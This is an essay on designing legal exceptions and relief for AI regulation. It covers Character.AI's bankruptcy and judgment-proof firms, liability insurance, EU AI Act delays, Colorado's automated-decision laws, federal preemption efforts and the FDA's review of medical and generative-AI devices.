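A plaintiff who wins still has to collect the money. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, so the lawsuits were not its stated reason.

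In December a buyer called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app, the brand and the AI models. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the bid at just over $32 million, and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of that is cash. Disney is to pay another $20 million, mainly for a license to some of the technology. Both sales need the court's approval, and the hearing is on December 7 and 8.

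That makes about $52 million, little more than the debt. People with injury claims generally share what is left with other creditors after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy have been paid. In 2024 Google had made a $2.7 billion deal to license some of Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders. Garcia alleged that this left behind "a shell of a company". If that is right, suing Google as a component supplier may be the only way for some victims to recover much.

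The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia have also intervened in the bankruptcy. Bryan Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, wants the court to pause the sale until it knows whether the company built its models on data it had no right to use. The new owner will receive the models but not the accounts of users under 18.

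A company's limited assets also weaken its incentive to prevent harm. Suppose an AI product has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is 0.01 × $10 billion, or $100 million. A precaution that costs $50 million would remove the risk, so it is worth buying. But a firm with $1 billion in assets can't lose more than $1 billion, so its expected loss is only 0.01 × $1 billion, or $10 million. If it cares only about money, it will decline the precaution. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

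The firm would need at least $5 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself. Even a very rich firm might decline it if victims would have trouble proving their case:

| Firm's assets | Chance that victims could prove their case | Firm's expected payment | Does it buy the $50 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100% | $10 million | No |
| $5 billion | 100% | $50 million | Breaks even |
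| $20 billion | 100% | $100 million | Yes |
| $20 billion | 20% | $20 million | No |

Real managers also care about their reputations, and most would not want to hurt anybody, so some firms would buy the precaution anyway. But relying on liability assumes that the threat of having to pay keeps companies careful, and in two of these rows that threat is too small.

The remedy depends on why liability falls short. If victims can't prove their case, record-keeping duties and presumptions like Europe's can help. If the firm can't pay, the law can require insurance. An insurer that had to cover the full $10 billion would charge at least $100 million or insist on the $50 million precaution, so the firm would do better to take the precaution. The United States already requires most interstate for-hire freight trucking companies to have at least $750,000 in liability coverage, and requires nuclear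 plants to contribute to a shared fund for accidents.

Neither requirement depends on the technology being new. A rule for AI could work the same way, with the amount of coverage set by the harm a product could plausibly do. It would fail where insurers refused to cover a risk because they did not know how to price it, or where the possible losses exceeded what they could pay. For those risks, a regulator would have to require precautions directly, before the product is in use.

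## Step 5: choose and draft the exception

If a request passes the first four steps, the best exception is usually the smallest departure from the baseline rule that resolves the complaint, because a small departure gives lobbyists less to influence and is easier to reverse. The options for adding a duty range from guidance, which does not change the law, to a licensing requirement, which bans an activity for anyone without permission.

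| Option | What it changes | Complaint it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on an existing rule | Nothing in the law; officials explain how they read it | The rule is unclear |
| Duty to keep or disclose evidence | What victims and regulators can find out | Victims cannot get the evidence |
| Amendment to one sector's law | The rule for machinery, say, or lending | No rule applies, or the rule fits badly, in that sector |
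| Cross-sector AI statute | The rules for AI wherever people use it | The same gap appears in many sectors |
| License | Who may act at all | No rule applies, and the harm would be irreversible or more than the company could pay for |

None of these fixes a rule that nobody enforces. Legislators also have to choose whom the rule will bind. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend binding the actor best placed to prevent the harm, and warn that rules become less targeted the further upstream they apply. A rule for chip manufacturers affects every use of the chips, while a rule for landlords affects only housing.

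Relief has its own range of options.

| Option | What it changes | Complaint it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | One company or group may ignore one rule, usually for a set time | The rule blocks something useful, and there is evidence that the alternative works |
| Supervised trial (sandbox) | A few companies work under relaxed rules while a regulator watches | The rule blocks something useful, but the evidence does not exist yet |
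| Safe harbor | Anyone who follows a stated practice counts as complying | The rule is unclear, or two rules demand the same thing twice |
| Preemption | One level of government displaces the laws of another | Laws in different places conflict |

If the evidence for a waiver would justify it for everyone, the regulator should rewrite the rule instead.

Britain's financial regulator opened an influential sandbox in 2016 that accepted any new financial product, with or without AI. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox. Companies that follow the regulator's guidance in a sandbox in good faith avoid fines under the Act but must still compensate anyone they injure. That is a sensible limit, because the trial is for the company's benefit and the injured person did not join it.

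Sandboxes have two weaknesses that drafting can reduce. The companies that apply are probably the ones most confident of doing well, so their results may overstate how well the rest of the industry would do. They also get a head start on competitors who must follow the full rule. A regulator can publish its admission criteria and every result, including the failures, so that everyone learns from the trial.

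### Whether to name the technology

Technology-neutral rules can become obsolete too, though King expected them to last longer. In 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that it called future-proof. The proposal mostly regulated uses, such as screening job applicants, whatever technique the software relied on. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and its general-purpose model had no single intended use for the law to regulate, so legislators added duties for such models. France, Germany and Italy objected that the Act should regulate the application of AI and not the technology, but without those duties it would have taken effect without covering the main development in the field.

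Neutral rules also have to be general, so a court, an agency or a standards committee fills in the details, and some of those details are political choices. The law professor Paul Ohm has defended laws that name a technology because they go out of date, which forces legislators to reconsider them. That assumes legislators return to these laws, but Congress left it to the Supreme Court to narrow the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

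A workable compromise is for the statute to state the duty in neutral terms and leave the technical details to a list that officials can update. The legislature should still decide who owes the duty and what harm it is meant to prevent.

### Definitions and thresholds

A law that names AI has to define it, and broad definitions also cover ordinary software. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a law on automated decisions, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers technology that processes personal data and computes output that people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone. A pocket calculator fits that description, so the law excludes calculators, spell-checkers, databases and spam filters. It excludes spreadsheets only if they need human analysis and don't use machine learning.

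The remaining limit is that the output must "materially influence" an important decision, such as one about a job or a lease. A landlord who adds up points for income and past evictions in a spreadsheet and then studies the totals owes applicants nothing under this law. If a company sells the same formula as an app and landlords rely on its scores, the law applies. Applicants are in the same position either way, so the exclusion is hard to defend under the same-treatment test.

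California's rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day, are narrower. They apply only if the software substantially replaces human judgment, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*. A company can stay outside them by employing a reviewer who understands the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This keeps simple tools such as calculators out of the rules, but it works only if the reviewer really does the job, and a reviewer who gets 400 files a day probably won't.

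Numerical thresholds have a different problem because they become outdated. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. If developers needed only a third as much computing each year to get the same abilities, then after two years a model as capable as one at the threshold would need only 10²⁵/9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, and the presumption would not cover it. Cheaper chips could also bring many unremarkable models above the threshold. The Act lets the Commission change the number without passing a new law. California uses a simpler method for its annual revenue threshold of about $28 million, which it adjusts periodically. But revenue measures what a company can afford, and a small firm can screen many tenants, so California also covers businesses that process the personal information of at least 100,000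 consumers or households a year.

### Review dates and reports

An expiry date makes the supporters of an exception defend it again, but only if somebody has collected evidence by then. Colorado's law gives companies 60 days to fix most violations before the attorney general can sue. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many lawsuits the office filed and how many companies got a chance to fix a violation. But the reporting duty is in the same subsection as the 60-day grace period, so both expire on January 1, 2030, and legislators will get two reports, in 2028 and 2029.

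The reports also measure the wrong things. They will show how much work the attorney general did, but not how many people asked a human to reconsider a decision or how often the review changed the decision. A company that uses the software could easily supply both numbers, which would show whether the right to a review is worth keeping.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, combines product safety law with law that protects rights. Europe already required manufacturers of toys and machinery to check their products against legal requirements before selling them, usually by following technical standards. The Act extends this method to "high-risk" AI, both inside such products and in stand-alone software for fields such as employment, education, credit and policing. The provider must manage risks, document the system, check its data and allow for human oversight, and in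 many cases it then certifies its own compliance. To protect rights, the Act bans some practices, including social scoring, and requires public services to assess how certain high-risk systems would affect people's fundamental rights.

Requiring a check before sale is hardly an exception for AI inside a toy, because the toy's other parts already face the same kind of check. For stand-alone software, it is a real departure. Discrimination law covered a program that ranked job applicants, but nobody had to test the program before selling it. The Commission could justify the change by how many people one system can affect and how little a rejected applicant can find out. Both points also apply to a simple scoring formula, yet the Act's definition leaves out software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so that part of the exception fails the same-treatment test. The Commission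 had to persuade Parliament and the national governments that the risk was real, and once the duties apply, the provider has to show that its system complies.

Most of the high-risk duties have not started. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them, as the law firm Cooley explains:

| Duty | Old start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk stand-alone software, such as hiring tools | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
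| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| At least one sandbox in every member state | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |

The main reason was that the technical standards were not ready, so companies would have had to prove compliance without them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the same explanation. This is a good argument for relief, because anyone could check whether the standards existed, and the same argument would apply to a toy with no software.

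For some products, the 16-month delay works as an open-ended exemption. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin don't have to meet them until their design changes significantly. A hiring program that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid for years the duties it would have had to meet under the old timetable. Industry also has a large role in the committees that write the standards, and companies that benefit from the delay should not control when it ends. A fixed end date, which the Omnibus uses, is therefore safer than one that depends on when the committees finish.

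The Omnibus also moved some duties for machinery with AI safety components, which had faced both the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation. Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply to this machinery directly, and the Commission must add the relevant safety requirements to the machinery rules. Amending a sector's law is a smaller departure than applying a cross-sector statute, and it spares manufacturers a second set of paperwork.

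A provider may decide for itself that its system is not high-risk, for example because the system only performs a narrow procedural task. The Commission wanted to stop requiring these providers to list their systems in a public database. Parliament and the governments kept the requirement but simplified the form. They were right to keep it, because people can't challenge an exemption they don't know about.

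The Omnibus also added a ban, which has applied since December 2, 2026, on AI systems for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a general image generator if it can easily produce such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. Someone with ordinary editing software can do the same harm, but each picture takes skill and hours of work. An AI tool lets anyone do it in seconds, which reduces the effort required in the way Lessig described for spam. The safeguard condition also puts the duty on the company that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

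### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed its first AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, it required developers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, with risk management programs and impact assessments. The law never took effect. Its start date was first February 2026 and then June 30, 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

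In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* summarizes its six constitutional claims. The federal government joined the lawsuit two weeks later, the first time it had joined a challenge to a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department argued that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact. That objection isn't specific to AI, because federal employment law has restricted disparate impact for decades, whether or not employers use AI to hire.

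Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law for the time being, and on May 14, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) quotes Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored the new bill, calling the old one "pretty aggressive".

The new law drops the impact assessments. A business that uses automated technology in an important decision has to:

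- tell people beforehand that it does so, which a prominent public notice can cover
- explain a bad outcome in plain language within 30 days, including the part the software played
- let people correct wrong data, and offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable"
- keep records for at least three years

Developers have to tell their business customers what the software is for and where it fails. A contract between a developer and a customer can't make either one pay for the other's discrimination. Using automated technology is not a defense under any other law. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, but people keep their existing rights to sue for discrimination.

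The first law was hard to justify. Discrimination was already illegal but hard to prove, and an impact assessment in a company's files does little for a rejected applicant who doesn't know software was involved. The duty of care was also vague. Curl and Rozenshtein mention at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible, so a company could satisfy one while violating another.

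The second law fits the complaint better. Its sponsors argued that people who lose a job or a home to automated technology deserve to know what criteria the decision used, according to Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Someone rejected by a human manager might say the same. American lenders already have to give reasons for refusing credit, whatever method they use, and Colorado lets them meet the new duty with the federal notice if it contains enough information. Extending the lenders' duty to landlords and employers would treat everyone alike, but it would require a letter for every discarded résumé. Software can generate the letter from data it already holds, which is a fair reason to start with automated decisions.

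The exemptions show that a cross-sector law may add little in sectors with their own rules. Most of the duties do not apply to medical devices that the FDA oversees or to most decisions by hospitals and doctors' offices. Insurers that follow Colorado's existing rules on algorithms also count as complying.

Both sides have little evidence. Neither version has yet been applied to a decision, so there is no evidence of what it prevents. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that the state has not published an estimate of compliance costs. The privacy group EPIC and two allies want stronger rules, and EPIC has said that the rewrite removed important safety and testing requirements.

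Enforcement may be limited. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the current fiscal year, assuming the law would require 0.4 of an extra employee. The law will be in force for only half of that year, and the department has other consumer protection staff, but the budget is still small for policing every large employer, landlord and lender in the state.

Businesses wanted more time, and the department responded with enforcement discretion, which means announcing that it won't enforce a rule that still applies. It said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objects that nobody has defined those violations and that the announcement doesn't bind the department later, and asks for either at least 12 months after the final rules or a written policy in the rules themselves. The written policy is a reasonable request whether or not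 the 12 months is, because companies can't plan around a promise in a cover letter and consumers can't tell which violations the state will ignore.

### Federal attempts to displace state law

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation into a budget bill. With some exceptions, it would have barred states from enforcing laws regulating AI models or automated decisions. Supporters argued that companies would otherwise face 50 different sets of rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects singers from AI imitations of their voices, moved to strike the provision, and on July 1 the Senate did so by 99 to 1.

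Companies in many industries face 50 sets of rules, and insurers have for more than a century. Congress overrides state safety standards for cars, but it wrote federal standards to replace them. The moratorium contained no such standards, so only general law would have been left to address the harms that the state laws covered. Its sponsors needed to show which state laws did more harm than good. The provision also threatened a law on singers' voices, which suggests that they had not separated the harmful laws from the rest.

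House leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defense bill that November, according to Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, but that attempt also failed. On December 11, 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It told the attorney general to form a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) follows the events since then:

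- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the FTC proposed a statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law.
- In November Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a plan that would let states keep stricter laws than the federal one.

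An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a judge that a particular law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. The administration should bear that burden. The best test case ended without a ruling on Colorado's original law because the state rewrote it. But the order can achieve its aim without a court victory, because a state that fears a lawsuit or losing broadband money may weaken a law that a court would have upheld.

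Congress has a better claim to make the choice, and its proposals have become narrower. In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft that would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, as eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports. In July they introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill sets federal duties in those areas, so it would replace the state rules instead of only removing them. States could still protect children, apply their general laws and regulate businesses that use AI.

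The distinction between developing and using AI is sensible. A developer can't easily train a separate model for each state, so if state rules on training conflict, the strictest state could end up setting the rule for everyone. A landlord in Denver already follows Colorado's housing law, so another local rule on using AI would be nothing unusual. The distinction would fail if courts counted a landlord who adapts a model to score tenants as a developer.

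Trahan's November plan makes federal law a floor, so states may exceed it. This keeps the protection but gives up much of the uniformity that companies wanted. Somebody would also have to decide which state laws count as "more protective". For example, a state might require fewer audits than federal law does but publish all the results. If the bill does not say who decides, the courts will have to judge each state law separately. Democrats take over the House in January 2027, so a bill with a floor now looks more likely than one with a ceiling, though it would need the president's signature.

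### How exceptions fail

Many bad exceptions can be recognized from the text of the bill and its budget, before anyone has applied them.

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| The definition covers too much | A long list of excluded products, which grows with each draft |
| The rule targets the wrong actor | The company that must comply can't see or change the cause of the harm |
| Duties start before anyone can meet them | The standards or final rules don't exist, and the start date keeps moving |
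| Relief leaves a gap | The bill lists the laws it would cancel but not what will protect people instead |
| A temporary exception becomes permanent | It has an expiry date, but nobody has to collect results |
| The exception favors the companies that wrote it | The conditions match one firm's existing practice, or exempt products already on sale |
| Nobody will enforce the rule | No new staff, and victims can't sue |

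A single sign may have an innocent explanation. Colorado's list of excluded products is clumsy, for example, but a small business can read it and learn that its spell-checker is exempt.

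## Medicine: proof before sale and software that is exempt

The United States already requires premarket review of medical devices, so most requests about AI in medicine are for relief from it. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, whatever technique it uses. A program that schedules a hospital's operating rooms is not a device, even if it uses machine learning, but a one-line formula that tells diabetic patients how much insulin to inject is. The FDA says it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", as quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an article by a consultancy that helps companies get such products to market.

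The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most low-risk devices, such as tongue depressors, need no review. The others reach the market by three main routes.

| Route | Which products | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | Mostly moderate-risk products that resemble one already on sale | "Substantial equivalence": the same intended use, and no less safety or effectiveness than the older product |
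| De Novo | Low- or moderate-risk products with no suitable predecessor | That controls such as required tests and labels give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| Premarket approval | The highest-risk products | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness from scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials |

The FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI devices since 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Most are for radiology, cardiology or neurology. Most also came through the 510(k) route, which requires makers to show that a product is about as good as an older one. They can often do this without a clinical trial.

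### AI that met the ordinary standard

A Swedish trial is good evidence that AI can be tested in the usual way, at least when the software has one job, although people who want lighter treatment for AI sometimes argue that it can't. Gommers and colleagues, who published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, compared two ways of reading mammograms in about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read every image, which is common in Europe. In the other, software scored each image for risk, and one radiologist read most of them while two read the riskiest.

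Screening caught 80.5 percent of the breast cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the other group, with no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that the radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but that difference could be chance. Some cancers found at screening would never have done any harm, so a clear fall in the number found between screenings would have shown that the software was catching dangerous ones early.

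The result may not carry over to the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. The trial also took so long that a developer could have replaced its model several times between the first enrollments in 2021 and the full results.

Software that works without a specialist has also met the ordinary standard. In 2018 the FDA used the De Novo route to authorize a program that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients in primary care offices. It correctly identified about 87 percent of the patients with eye damage and about 90 percent of those without it.

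### Updates within agreed limits

A maker normally has to file a new application before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For software that improves with more data, this could mean filing several times a year. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes in its original application which changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what results would count as failure. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then retrain the software within those limits without filing again, as Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (2025) explains.

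The first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress authorized them for any device in December 2022, so the exception passes the same-treatment test.

An update plan can let a program get steadily worse if it compares each new version only with the last one. Suppose a program catches 94 percent of collapsed lungs on X-rays, and its plan allows each new version to catch up to two percentage points fewer than the last. After five updates that each lose two points, the program catches 84 percent, even though its maker has followed the plan. If the plan instead compares every version with the original, the rate cannot fall below 92 percent. The 510(k) route has the same weakness, because the older product used for comparison may itself have reached the market by comparison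 with a still older one.

### Decision support that needs no review

Congress granted broader relief in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Act took some kinds of software out of the definition of a device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency reads the part about software that advises clinicians. Such software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitors.
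2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The Swedish mammography software would fail the first criterion, and an app that advises patients directly fails the third. The exclusion does not mention AI. It treats qualifying software much like a medical textbook, which no regulator approves because a trained reader decides how to apply it to the patient.

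The FDA used to read the third criterion to mean that software should offer a list of options, because it thought a single answer looked too much like an instruction. Under the January 2026 guidance, the agency does not enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This is enforcement discretion, so the agency could reverse this policy. For now, the FDA does not expect makers of such products to apply for review or even to register them, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025).

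The change makes sense when only one treatment is appropriate, since a doctor treating scurvy gains nothing from a program that has to list an alternative to vitamin C. But the maker decides when that is the case, and it does not have to show its reasoning to anyone outside the company before the product goes on sale.

Both kinds of relief assume that clinicians can check what the software recommends, but experiments give reason to doubt that they do this well. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with breathing failure. Without AI advice, the clinicians made the right diagnosis 73 percent of the time. Advice from a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, but advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. When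 the biased model also showed which parts of the X-ray it had relied on, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two declines could have been due to chance.

Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced.

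These settings were artificial and involved no real patients, and exempt software is not allowed to read images. But a radiologist can look at an image again, while a doctor with fifteen minutes for a patient cannot reread the forty studies behind a recommendation. A language model may also give a convincing reason for a wrong answer.

The exclusion may be justified even if doctors miss some of the software's mistakes. If software is wrong in 2 cases out of 100 and doctors catch half of its mistakes, one wrong decision remains, which may be fewer than the doctors would have made alone. But this calculation depends on the software's error rate, which the exclusion doesn't require anyone to measure. The fourth criterion covers only whether professionals can review the software's reasoning, not whether they notice its mistakes, which is what patients' safety depends on. For decisions that could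 seriously hurt somebody, makers could test this by planting wrong recommendations among right ones and counting how many of the wrong ones clinicians reject.

### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text or images, is rare among FDA-authorized medical devices. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorized a device that uses it. Innolitics counts UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a product that contains a language model, but describes it as a conversational interface to a fixed medical protocol.

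On August 18, 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is not guidance, and the FDA deliberately left open whether its existing powers would cover the ideas in it. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away, since important guidance came years after the agency's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices.

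The FDA's usual method is to test software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, which assumes that the maker knows roughly what users will enter. The agency is considering a new approach for generative AI because that method may not suit it. In *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, Eglovitch (2026) quotes the agency as saying that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical".

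The FDA would place each function of a device on a grid according to how independently it acts and how much harm, from limited to severe, could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four levels of independence.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing anyone | A score for a patient's risk of future heart disease |
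| Gives information that directs action | A strongly worded recommendation to go to an emergency room |
| Acts under a health professional's supervision | Starting a set of hospital orders that a clinician oversees |
| Acts fully on its own | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat |

A function that only gives information can still be risky. In the FDA's examples, as listed by Innolitics, advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low on the grid, while advice on adjusting an insulin dose ranks high. A program that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

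The FDA would judge an output by what it does, whatever its wording. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that adding "talk to your doctor" might not stop an output from counting as an instruction. A conversation may begin with general information and drift into instructions, so the agency is considering the whole exchange. Functions that serve patients could carry more risk, because patients may be less able than clinicians to recognize a bad answer. Software would count as a danger if it sent too many people to the emergency room or too few.

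**Testing modeled on doctors.** Medical schools can't examine students on every patient they will ever meet, so they test a range of skills and then supervise graduates at work. The FDA is considering something similar, beginning with benchmark tests of the finished product. Testing the underlying model alone would not be enough. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups:

- Safety: recognizing emergencies, staying within the device's job, and admitting uncertainty. A device that refuses too often also fails.
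- Clinical proficiency: medical knowledge, gathering information, calculating doses and communicating clearly.
- Generalizability: consistent answers when someone rewords a question, and comparable performance for different groups of patients.
- Agentic conduct, for devices that carry out several steps by themselves: for example, stopping for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

The graders, including any language models, would have to be independent of the device maker and the model's developer. The FDA also warns that a model may have seen the questions in public benchmarks during training.

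The maker would then confirm that the device works in something closer to real use. The FDA describes five ways to do this, in order of rigor:

1. Retrospective evaluation runs the device on information from real past patients.
2. In a shadow deployment, the device runs in a working clinic, but the people treating patients never see its output.
3. Trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
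4. Clinicians judge the device's performance on real cases.
5. A prospective study follows patients from the start, sometimes with random assignment.

Not every device would need a prospective study. Shadow deployment is cheap and safe, but it can't show whether doctors would accept the device's mistakes, as doctors did in the experiments on checking.

For questions with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. A device that matches the median clinician would do worse than about half of all clinicians. It would help patients who would otherwise see nobody but could harm patients who would otherwise see an excellent specialist, so the right comparison depends on the care the device would replace.

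Lenz (2026) argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the two stages amount to verification and validation, which device makers already do under those names. Covington also found no sign that the FDA intends a separate standard of evidence for generative AI. The proposal therefore changes the method of proof but leaves the maker's burden largely unchanged, with one important exception.

### Less proof before sale, more monitoring after

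The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitored it more closely afterward. The maker might repeat the benchmark tests periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance.

Innolitics strongly favors the idea. It argues that a premarket study tests only one version of the model on one group of patients, and that the cost of the study can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Monitoring would continue as the model and its users changed. Innolitics has a commercial interest in cheaper premarket evidence, but its point about testing a single version is sound.

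Monitoring is weakest against rare, serious errors. Suppose a device has a million conversations a year and makes a serious error in one of every 2,000, and clinicians review 1 percent of the conversations. They would find about 5 of the 500 errors. If an update then doubled the error rate, they would find about 10 the following year. An alarm set at 10 detected errors a year would go off falsely in about 3 percent of ordinary years and still miss the doubling about 46 percent of the time. Repeating a benchmark of 100,000 test conversations would reveal the change at once, with about 100 errors instead of 50, but only if the errors arise in the kinds of conversations the benchmark includes. The FDA suggests both methods, and a device would need both.

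The best argument for the trade is that a maker can monitor software remotely and withdraw it overnight, unlike a hip implant. That is true of any connected software, so a rule based on this argument should cover all of it. Lenz points out that FDA guidance for other devices already allows later data to sometimes make up for uncertainty before sale, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. If the FDA accepts the trade for generative AI, makers of other devices can reasonably ask for the same.

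According to MedTech Dive, a related trial called TEMPO exempts participants from premarket authorization while they collect data from real use. The same approach could suit generative AI if the FDA limits the number of patients at first.

### What the commenters wanted

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports using the two axes to decide how much evidence a maker needs, but doesn't want them to become a second classification system beside the one in the statute. It also wants worked examples, and warns that companies would design around sharp lines. Both requests are sensible, since two makers could now place the same chatbot in different positions on the grid.

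The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", because passing a test does not give software general human abilities. This points to a real flaw in the comparison with doctors. Examiners can assume that someone who answers hard questions about the heart would also notice that a chart belongs to the wrong patient, but they can't assume this about software, so its test scores should count only for the tasks they cover. The Chamber is less convincing when it resists treating tools for patients as presumptively riskier. A patient who gets a wrong dose from an app has no professional to catch it. Some tools for patients do carry little risk, as the Chamber says, such as one that prepares questions for a doctor's visit, but their makers can show that they are safer.

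The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, called for risk-based oversight. Other provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their products (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Doctors have an obvious interest in this because of the malpractice risk, but they are right that a clinic cannot test a model it can't see inside. The clinic still chooses where to use the device, and it should answer for that choice.

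One proposal would help close the information gap by letting the developer of an underlying model give the FDA a confidential file on how the model was trained and where it fails. Device makers could cite the file in their applications, but it would not authorize the model for any use. Filing would be voluntary, and the FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". The agency could add an incentive by asking for more testing when a device relies on a model without a file.

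Commenters had also disagreed after an earlier FDA meeting on generative AI. AdvaMed, the device industry's lobby group, thought the agency's powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025). A more immediate issue for radiologists is a petition to exempt some software for reading scans from 510(k) notification, on which the American College of Radiology (2026) has commented. The law lets the FDA exempt any moderate-risk device that doesn't need notification to be safe. The petitioner should therefore have to show that reviews of this software no longer catch anything important.

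### AI in place of the clinician

Doctronic has had relief from both Utah, which waived its licensing rules, and the FDA, which has not intervened. Software that renews prescriptions by itself can't qualify for the decision-support exclusion because no professional reviews its reasoning. The FDA also lists prescribing as an example of a function that acts.

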